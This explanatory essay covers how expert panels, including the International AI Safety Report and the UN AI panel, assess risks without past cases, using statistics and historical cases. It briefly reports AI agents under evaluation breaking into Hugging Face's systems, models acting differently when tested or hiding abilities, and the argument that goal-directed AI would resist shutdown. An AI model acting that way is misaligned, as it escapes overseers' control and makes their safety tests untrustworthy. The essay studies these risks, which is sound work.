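# How expert bodies assess risks that have no record of past harm

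## Expert assessments and the missing record

An expert assessment is a report in which a panel of specialists tells decision-makers what researchers know about a question. Assessments of danger usually rely on counts of past harm. Insurers, for example, can estimate how many houses will burn next year because they know how many burned in each of the last fifty years. A harm's observational record is the set of its past cases, when there are enough of them to estimate how often it occurs.

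Some risks have no record of past harm. When two chemists warned in 1974 that refrigerant gases would thin the ozone layer, nobody had measured any thinning. No engineered pathogen has yet caused a pandemic, and no AI system has permanently escaped human control. Governments still ask expert panels how likely such harms are and how bad they would be, and the panels cannot answer by counting past cases. Governments then face the evidence dilemma of choosing between acting on thin evidence, perhaps wrongly, and waiting for firm evidence, perhaps too long.

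### What an assessment body does

An assessment body is a panel that decision-makers commission to synthesise what researchers know about a question, usually without recommending policy. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists review the published literature, and representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary line by line. The cycle takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024).

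A single study produces new data on a narrow question. Members of an assessment body read existing studies and mostly run no experiments themselves. They decide how much weight each study deserves when the results conflict, and identify where the evidence runs out. A survey collects answers from many respondents, who need not have read the same evidence and never have to defend their answers to one another. An assessment may use surveys, but its authors debate the evidence and put their names to a common text. Unlike regulators, assessment bodies do not make or enforce binding rules. The United Nations' *FAQ* on its AI panel says the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

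Pouget and colleagues give two reasons for assessments to stop short of recommendations: neutrality protects the scientists' credibility, and it keeps them out of international politics. Assessing a risk is also a different job from deciding what to do about it. Two governments can agree that a harm has a 1% chance of happening and still disagree about how much they would pay to avoid it, and expertise in the harm does not settle that disagreement. The two jobs are not fully separate, because the choice of which harms to examine already influences the reader. Although the first international AI assessment made no policy recommendations, Ireland's representative on its advisory panel recorded a dissent that its tone was "excessively negative".

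### The two international assessments of AI

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, the British government commissioned a report on what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report* (2024), drew on 75 experts. The first full edition followed in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*, and the second in February 2026.

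Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that second edition. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the writing team of more than 30 people, and over 100 experts contributed in all. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, who give only technical feedback. The writers have full discretion over the text and make no specific policy recommendations. They cover what they call emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of the capabilities of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

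The other assessment comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, here the UN Panel. *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution adopted in August, created the panel with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. More than 2,600 people applied, and the Secretary-General proposed 40. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over an American objection to what a US delegate, quoted by the Inquirer, called "the nontransparent way" of choosing them. The members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

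The resolution calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus thematic briefs, on AI's opportunities and risks, excluding military uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* as a text of "broad consensus" in July, about four months after its first meeting. UN officials have no power to review or approve the panel's findings. The next annual report is due for an intergovernmental meeting in May 2027, according to the page for the *Preliminary Report*.

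Agreement between the two assessments does not amount to two independent confirmations. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Two members of the UN Panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are also senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the UN Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its claims.

Independence from funders and governments is a separate worry. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the UN Panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and publishes no declarations of individual members' interests. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest, but readers cannot see what they disclosed. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture, but they object that outsiders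 have no way to check whether the panel is independent.

### Why a record can be missing

The simplest case of a missing record is a harm that has never occurred. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the breach came to a halt. The UN Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), which announced a brief on the episode, defines loss of control more loosely, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. There are still no past cases under the first definition, but the breach arguably counts as one under the second.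 The Panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats its uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

Mass unemployment caused by AI has not happened either, but assessors can start from partial analogues. Earlier waves of automation destroyed occupations and created others, and the UN Panel reports that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. Assessors then have to argue about how closely AI resembles these earlier waves. The resemblance is limited because those waves mainly changed physical work, while AI affects writing, programming and diagnosis. The UN Panel lists the effect on jobs among the questions on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

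Some harms or near misses may well have happened where assessors cannot see them. The UN Panel notes that government experts mostly receive the test data that AI developers choose to share. Pouget and colleagues found that the 2024 interim report was written without any mechanism for taking in classified or proprietary data. Other records are public but incomplete. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-assisted scams and blackmail as well documented, but with little systematic data on how common they are. A public count of zero may therefore mean only that incidents were not disclosed. More sophisticated inference will not fix this, but better access might, as might compulsory incident reporting of the kind the European Union is introducing for high-risk AI systems.

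### What zero events can rule out

Suppose the record really is complete and really is clean. It still has some value as evidence, and statisticians can say how much.

If an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n when n is above about 30. This is the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with up to 4 such outcomes per 1,000 operations, or up to 12 per 100.

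Years can also serve as trials. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, which makes a little over 80 years without an event. The bound is 3/80, or roughly 4% a year. This is weak, because a rate just under the bound would give about a 31% chance of at least one event in the next decade. Excluding a rate of 1% a year takes about 300 event-free years, and excluding a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000. General-purpose chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, and by the exact formula, four event-free years would exclude only rates above 53% a year.

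The bound is also easy to misuse. It is the highest rate that fits the data, so it is high when there are few data, even if the danger is small. An official who treats it as a best estimate can rank a harmless new technology as more dangerous than an old one known to kill people. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such a cautious figure in further calculations can backfire. They recommend a Bayesian approach, in which the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the rate based on everything known before the count, and then updates it using the clean record.

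Choosing a prior meant to express no knowledge does not avoid that judgement, because there are several such priors and they give different estimates. After 80 years without an event, a uniform prior gives an average estimate of 1.2% a year, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.6%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that it is "better to be candid than conservative", which means putting the real background knowledge into the prior, where others can criticize it. That knowledge largely determines the estimate when there are no events to count.

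All of this assumes that conditions stay the same. They did not for nuclear weapons, which one state had in 1945 and nine have now, and they are changing much faster for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A year without accidents among the earlier agents is little evidence that their successors are safe. Safety tests have a related problem. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

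How tightly a clean record limits next year's risk depends on whether the danger is constant or growing. A clean record of any length rules out, at the 95% level, an expected total of more than about three events over the whole period, because a process that averages three events produces none about 5% of the time. If the danger is constant, 80 clean years limit the expected number to less than 0.04 per year. If it doubles every year, next year's expected number is about equal to the total for all earlier years, so the limit for next year alone is about three events, which would mean a 95% chance of at least one. That limit is about the same after 80 clean years as after ten. Nobody has shown that any danger from AI doubles annually, and better safeguards could make it fall, but estimating the trend requires evidence other than the clean record.

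Some philosophers argue that humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody could ever observe a record that included human extinction. Others reject this inference.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Economists and philosophers often reserve the word "risk" for cases, such as house fires, where the possible outcomes are known and their probabilities can be estimated from data. Uncertainty means that people can name the outcome but have no agreed basis for estimating its probability. Whether AI will enable a small group to cause a pandemic is uncertain in this sense. The UN Panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, and that the actual extent of the danger remains poorly understood. Ignorance means that people have not thought of the outcome at all. When manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons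 as refrigerants around 1930, they wanted something that would not burn or poison anyone, and nobody considered that it might damage the ozone layer.

Most of what follows concerns uncertainty, where experts can at least argue about a harm they have identified. Ignorance is harder to deal with because no one can estimate the probability of a harm no one has thought of. A panel can search widely, invite outsiders to propose harms it has missed, and avoid presenting its list as complete.

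### The steps of an assessment

The work runs roughly in this order, though trouble at a later step often sends people back to an earlier one.

1. Fix the question: which harm, over what period, and what would count as a case of it. The two definitions of loss of control show how much hangs on the wording.
2. Choose the authors, and disclose their interests and the funding.
3. Find out why the record is missing, and whether someone outside the panel holds part of it.
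4. Gather the evidence that can stand in for a record. For future AI capabilities Bengio and colleagues relied on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis, all published before December 2025.
5. Where the evidence gives out, obtain experts' judgements as probabilities or ranges, by a procedure designed to limit known biases, and combine them.
6. Build scenarios, internally consistent descriptions of ways the future could go. The 2026 Safety Report has four for AI progress up to 2030, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) developed and which run from stagnation to acceleration.
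7. Draft the findings, stating how strong the evidence is for each and where the authors disagree.
8. Send the draft to people who did not write it. Outside subject specialists read early drafts of the Safety Report. The governments' nominees, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society then read a consolidated draft, and the writers decided which comments to accept.
9. Publish, with a date for doing it again.

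## The evidence dilemma: acting too early or waiting too long

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) traces the evidence dilemma to the fast and unpredictable progress of general-purpose AI. Early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence might leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities jump suddenly. As an example of sudden change, the report cites academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

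### How the wording changed

The February 2026 edition and the UN Panel's July 2026 report describe the same dilemma in different terms.

| Version | Why evidence is short | Danger of acting early | Danger of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, January 2025 | Capabilities advance quickly and unpredictably | Measures may be ineffective or unnecessary | Society may be unprepared, or mitigation impossible |
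| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Evidence emerges slowly and is hard to assess | Measures may be ineffective or harmful, and may become entrenched | Society may be vulnerable |
| UN Panel, July 2026 | Evidence lags behind the pace of development | Decisions lack sufficient scientific grounding | It may be too late to intervene |

The 2026 wording replaces "unnecessary" with "harmful", so a government that follows it needs evidence about its measures as well as about the risk. A measure is unnecessary if the danger turns out not to exist, but it can be ineffective or harmful even when the danger is real. The 2026 wording also omits the warning that mitigation might become impossible. This weakens the case for acting early, because a vulnerable society may still be able to catch up. The UN Panel restored this warning but did not mention the damage a bad measure can do.

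Neither body tells governments which error to prefer. At the launch of the panel's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), but this was his own advice, not a finding of the panel.

### Testing the premises

The dilemma rests on three premises:

- Evidence of harm arrives later than the capabilities that could cause it.
- Measures based on thin evidence may fail, do damage or be hard to remove.
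- Measures that wait for firm evidence may come too late to work.

Evidence about AI risks lags behind the technology. Work on the first Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had far outperformed earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear this in mind when reading the report's risk assessments. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months, whereas major laws usually take years to pass.

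Bengio and colleagues attribute part of this lag to information that developers keep private. A government can shorten that part by requiring disclosure, but it cannot shorten the wait for a harm that takes ten years to appear.

Early measures can also lose their effect. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since improved their models by letting them compute for longer when answering a question, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold. There is less evidence that bad AI rules become entrenched. The UN Panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument and found that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. Without such measurements, officials may keep a useless rule for a long time.

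Whether late measures still help depends on the harm. A company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model once people can download its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

A simple calculation can compare acting now with waiting. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of acting now, and L the loss that early action would prevent but later action would not. Acting now is better on average when pL is greater than C. If late measures would work as well as early ones, L is zero and waiting is always better. If L is 50 times C, any probability above 2% justifies acting now. The calculation ignores intermediate steps, such as preparing a measure without imposing it, and it requires an estimate of p, which has to be made without a record of past harm.

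### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, the economy and daily life have adjusted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He recalled a British royal commission of the early 1900s that thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

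Collingridge worried that technologies would become entrenched, whereas the 2026 Safety Report warns of entrenched measures. The Safety Report tries to give governments better evidence sooner, but Collingridge doubted that forecasts would ever be good enough, and advised decision-makers to prefer options they could easily correct after discovering a mistake. On that view, releasing a model's weights needs a stronger justification than offering the same model through a website, and a permanent ban needs a stronger one than a rule that expires in two years.

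### Acting too early: swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratories identified the virus as a type found in pigs, and blood tests later suggested it had infected more than 200 soldiers. Virologists linked such viruses to the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. They knew of several past pandemics, but had no record of how often a small outbreak of a new strain led to one.

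The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg reconstructed what followed in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study for the US health secretary. The government's expert advisers agreed that an epidemic was possible. They privately estimated its probability at about 2% to 20%, but the politicians never received those numbers. The director of the Center for Disease Control wrote of a "strong possibility". The health secretary at the time told the White House budget office that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

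In March 1976, President Gerald Ford announced that the government would vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, at a cost of $135 million. Vaccination began on 1 October, and about 40 million people had received the vaccine by 16 December, when officials suspended the programme after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The epidemic never came, but more than 500 vaccinated people developed the syndrome and about 30 of them died. Epidemiologists later put the added risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

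That does not prove the decision was wrong. Estimates at the time put the American death toll of the 1957 pandemic at about 70,000, so a 2% chance of a repeat amounts to 1,400 expected deaths. Vaccination would not have prevented all of them, but the vaccine caused far fewer deaths than that.

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticised how officials had decided. Vaccine takes months to make, so the government had to order it in the spring, but it could decide later whether to use it. Officials treated the two decisions as one and set no date or finding that would make them reconsider. One adviser had raised the possibility of stockpiling the vaccine. Others made the serious objection that flu could spread faster than clinics could vaccinate. But the programme went ahead even after the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak.

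### Waiting too long: BSE from 1989 to 1996

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. Two years later the government asked a working party of four scientists, led by the zoologist Richard Southwood, to assess the disease's implications. There were no known human cases. The group reasoned largely from scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for more than two centuries without any sign that people could catch it.

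In February 1989 the working party concluded that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. It added that if this judgement was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious". It also expected 17,000 to 20,000 cases in cattle altogether, but Britain eventually had over 180,000. On 20 March 1996 the government announced ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, and said that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation. The new form has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom.

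Ministers had taken some precautions. They banned the feeding of cattle and sheep remains to cattle in 1988, and in November 1989 they banned brain, spinal cord and some other offal from human food, which went further than Southwood's group had proposed. But enforcement was poor. A public inquiry under Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that officials had kept citing the Southwood report as if it had proved the risk was remote, and had overlooked its warning. In 1990 vets found a similar disease in a domestic cat, a species not known to catch scrapie. That weakened the analogy with sheep, but ministers kept telling the public that beef was safe. Because the human disease takes years to appear, much of the exposure had happened long before 1996.

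Southwood's group was more open about its uncertainty than the swine flu advisers had been, but readers of its report remembered the low probability and forgot how bad the outcome would be if the group was wrong. An assessment body that calls a catastrophic harm "unlikely" should expect its readers to do the same, and should state the severity of the harm in the same sentence as its probability.

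### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

AI researchers have argued since 2024 about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors wrote in *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024) that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that major laws would do more harm than good if legislators did not understand the risks. They still wanted governments to act, and the copy of their statement published by Stanford RegLab lists more transparency about how companies design and develop AI among its priorities.

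The debate had immediate consequences in California, where legislators had passed the bill SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, undergo audits and report incidents, and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that many of those calling for evidence-based policy had also criticised the bill and doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe.

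*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to these calls. Its targets include the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that there are no past data for calibrating estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI, and that policymakers should not act on such estimates.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how they go about it, as a duty to print nutrition facts does. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules. Registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce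 the missing evidence, which a government may never get if it demands proof of harm before requiring them.

They add that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are easier to measure than others. A harm without precedent leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, in 1986. By the exact formula in the previous section, nine flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above 28% per flight. They also recall that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. They point out that five of the 2024 statement's 17 authors had company ties that the statement did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the statement's argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

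Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures that would generate evidence, including model registration, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and reports on how people use a system after release. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had nine of these fully in place and the United States had one. One objection is that the measures would burden developers, but Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. Another is that reports would lead to stricter rules, which they say would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

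The second reply is convincing. The first barely covers smaller firms, which have made no such promises. The two kinds of rule are also less distinct in practice. SB 1047 combined limits on release with audits and incident reports, which would have produced evidence, and the veto blocked them all.

The two sides have since moved closer together. In 2025, Bommasani and a larger group acknowledged that calls for evidence had sometimes served as an excuse for inaction, and proposed policies to produce evidence faster through testing before release, disclosure, monitoring and legal protection for outside researchers. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* presents their case for building scientific consensus, including consensus about what remains uncertain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts whom Newsom had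 asked for advice, quotes the first Safety Report on the evidence dilemma and recommends mechanisms that "actively and frequently generate evidence". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor still reject policies that depend on forecasts of catastrophe, but they support gathering evidence and making society more resilient to surprises.

Experts still disagree about how much evidence should justify a costly or restrictive measure, including those who write the assessments. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were all in the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

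### Proposed ways out

One proposal is an if-then commitment, an advance agreement to take a particular measure if a particular finding emerges. People who disagree about whether AI will ever help a novice build a biological weapon can still agree on what a developer should do if a test shows that it can. A similar plan in 1976 would have been to stockpile the vaccine and start injections after a second outbreak. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing risks as their models improve, many of which include conditional measures of this kind. Several developers also added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, which is a more cautious trigger than proof of danger.

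The trigger depends on a test, so it may never go off if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The companies also set their own thresholds, and the UN Panel notes that no outsider verifies them.

Disclosure requirements are less ambitious and easier to introduce. Bengio and colleagues report that by February 2026 China, the European Union and the United States had begun to adopt measures such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but say it is too early to know how useful the new transparency and reporting rules will be. Disclosure can reveal only what developers know, so it does not help with questions nobody has investigated, and tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards. The UN Panel, which calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", therefore also recommends monitoring AI systems once they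 are in use.

The most demanding proposal is to make developers show that a system is safe before they release it, as drug companies must for a new medicine. They could do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. But computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Requiring such assurances would stop all releases, but if a regulator accepted much weaker ones, its approval might rest on little more than the developer's opinion.

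When the evidence is thin, a developer can release a system if the regulator has to prove danger, but has to wait if the burden is on the developer to prove safety. If the system was in fact safe, people who would have benefited from it lose out during the delay, and they are also hard to count.

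## Evidence that can stand in for a record of harm

Without past cases to count, assessors estimate the probability of a harm from indirect evidence: known mechanisms, laboratory experiments, computer models, analogies and precursors.

### Substitutes for past cases

A mechanism is a process by which a cause would produce the harm. Assessors who know the mechanism know that the harm is possible and what would have to happen first, but not how often that happens or whether something else would stop it. Mechanisms are hard to establish for AI. Developers fit billions of numbers to data rather than designing a model's behaviour part by part, so they have no blueprint from which to predict what the model will do (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*). One familiar argument is that an AI system with a goal would resist shutdown because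 it could not reach the goal once it was off. This describes a possible mechanism, but not how often systems would resist. Assessors rely too heavily on a mechanism when they conclude that a harm will happen because it could, without asking what might interrupt the process.

A laboratory experiment can show that an effect is real and how large it is under controlled conditions. Most experiments on AI use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring models. Others, including trials with novices in biology, compare people with and without AI help. A high score shows that a model has a capability, but not who would use it for harm, how often they would try, or whether they would get past the target's defences. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate. A report that gives only test scores when the reader needs a probability or a number of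 victims is incomplete.

Assessors can use a computer model to work out what their assumptions imply in conditions nobody has experienced, such as the spread of a new virus. However, the results won't show the effects of any process the model's builders left out. Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks also rely largely on experts' estimates, because few measurements exist. The usual sign that assessors are relying too much on a model is that they vary only its inputs, then present the range of results as if it accounted for the chance that the model's structure is wrong.

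An analogy with a similar case gives assessors a starting estimate and suggests what to look for, but it cannot show that the two cases share the feature that matters. British scientists learned this when they used scrapie to judge the risk from BSE. The 2025 Safety Report, which Touzet and colleagues quote, says that scientists' understanding of general-purpose AI is closer to their understanding of growing brains or cells than of power plants. This weakens the analogy between AI and nuclear power, which is attractive because engineers have decades of practice in estimating the risk of reactor accidents. Assessors who use an analogy should say which difference would make them abandon it, and they are relying on it too much if they cannot name one.

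A precursor is an event that completes part of the path to a harm without causing the harm. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used an AI system to spy on companies and government agencies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) states that the system carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. The campaign shows that AI can do most of the work of a real intrusion, but not that it could shut down a country's power supply, which requires further steps against different defences.

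Some people wrongly treat every near miss as proof that disaster is close, and others as proof that the safeguards work. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Because the shuttles had come back safely, managers concluded that the damage was tolerable.

### Breaking a harm into a causal chain

Assessors can combine these kinds of evidence by splitting the path to a harm into steps. In a cyberattack on a power grid, for example, a group might decide to attack, enter the operator's network, reach the control system and cause a blackout. There may be data on some of these steps even if nobody has completed them all.

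If the four steps have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the probability of the whole chain is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.003. Doubling the probability of every step gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.048, which is sixteen times as high. An error of a factor of two may not seem large for any single step. The errors partly cancel if some estimates are too high and others too low, but not if a shared bias pushes them all in the same direction.

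Multiplying is correct only if each figure is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose one group in five is skilled. Skilled groups have a 0.8 probability of passing the second step and 0.4 of passing the third, while the others have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.025. The averages over all groups are still 0.2 and 0.1, and multiplying them gives 0.02. But the groups that pass the second step are mostly skilled, so they are more likely than average to pass the third. The true probability of passing both is 0.065, which raises the probability of the whole chain to almost 0.01, more than three times the original answer.

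A chain also describes only one route, and leaving out another route always makes the estimated total too low. If a disloyal employee could cause the same blackout with a probability of 0.01, and the analysts have not thought of this, the true total is about 0.013, however well they estimated the four steps. Leaving out a defence makes the estimated total too high.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

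The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, was the first large study to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in this way. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people over three years. American commercial reactors of the types they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record alone ruled out only meltdown rates above about 1.5% per reactor per year.

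Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts from the failure of a safety system and traces it back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. The team had data on pumps and valves, so it could estimate the probability of a meltdown without having seen one. It then calculated the health effects for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population.

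The team estimated the probability of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, about 300 times lower than the limit from the record alone. It put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. The team acknowledged that nobody could prove its list of accidents was complete, but thought it was unlikely to have missed an important one. In the executive summary, it wrote that 100 reactors were about as likely as a falling meteorite to kill 1,000 people in a given year.

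That summary worried Morris Udall, who chaired the congressional committee overseeing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound but found serious faults in the way the team had applied it:

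- Some of the data were inadequate and some of the statistical methods were wrong.
- The team had not dealt properly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems at once.
- The calculations were so hard to follow that outside experts could not check them properly.
- The executive summary played down the uncertainty and did not convey the full consequences of an accident.

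A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had shown why common causes matter. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the insulation around some cables, and the fire disabled several safety systems. But the operators improvised a way to keep the reactor cool, and Rasmussen's team had not accounted for that kind of improvisation. Because some of the team's errors understated the risk and others overstated it, Lewis and colleagues could not say whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the uncertainty was larger than the team had stated.

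The group recommended using the method to find out which accidents mattered most, and generally avoiding absolute probabilities where data were poor. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, was more sceptical and doubted that the method could give high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone showed.

The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979. On 28 March a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

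Rasmussen's team had listed small leaks and human error among the main contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. The study had therefore been a useful guide to weak points, but officials had not used it enough.

The accident is weaker evidence about the estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. If American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, that rate implied a 2% chance of a meltdown. The top of the stated range, a rate five times higher, implied about a 10% chance. One accident suggests that the estimate was too low but does not prove it.

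Rasmussen's team also treated tsunamis as a negligible risk, because designers had to allow for the largest waves they expected. In 2011 a tsunami larger than the designers of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant had allowed for knocked out the cooling of several reactors, and three melted down. The accident does not refute the team's figure, which covered only American plants, but the team had relied on the same kind of estimate by designers.

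### Quantitative models of AI risk

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapted these techniques to AI. They work at the research organisation SaferAI and tested their method on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. The analysts list types of attacker, target and attack. Their lists for cyberattacks gave 560 combinations, from which they kept a small, representative set.
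2. Build a model of each scenario from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chain of steps in an attempt, and the damage if it succeeds.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using incident reports and case studies. As a check, the team sent one expert a set of twelve probabilities after falsifying three of them, and he objected to all three.
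4. Choose indicators of what AI systems can do. The team used benchmarks, which are cheap and easy to repeat on new systems.
5. Estimate how AI changes each quantity. In a structured elicitation, experts say how likely a step would be to succeed if a given benchmark task were the hardest that the attacker's AI could reliably solve. The team also tried using language models in place of the experts.
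6. Combine the estimates. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the result and repeats this many times. The output is a range of possible damage, with probabilities.

As a simplified example, suppose 50 groups each make two attempts a year, each attempt has a 0.003 chance of success, and a success causes $10 million in damage. The expected damage is 100 × 0.003 × $10 million, or $3 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of passing one step in each attempt, the expected damage rises to $12 million a year. A benchmark score alone would not show this increase because it doesn't measure the number of attempts.

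For simplicity, Murray and colleagues set the probability of any route they had not modelled to zero. They also ignored the likelihood that more groups will attack as success becomes easier, and they acknowledge that their method probably understates rare, extreme losses. If AI systems hide their abilities during tests, every estimate that depends on those tests will be too low at once, which is another example of the common-cause problem. But some of their results can be checked. One of their models predicts that a type of ransomware attack will increase substantially once AI systems master a particular security benchmark, and the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice.

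*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the field's weaknesses, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts. Murray co-authored the paper, so it is partly self-criticism. Most current models treat their quantities as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling the connections is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five quantities to 45 for ten. Adding detail can make a model less reliable if the extra numbers are guesses. Most models also assume that defences stay fixed, while real defenders and attackers keep adapting to each other.

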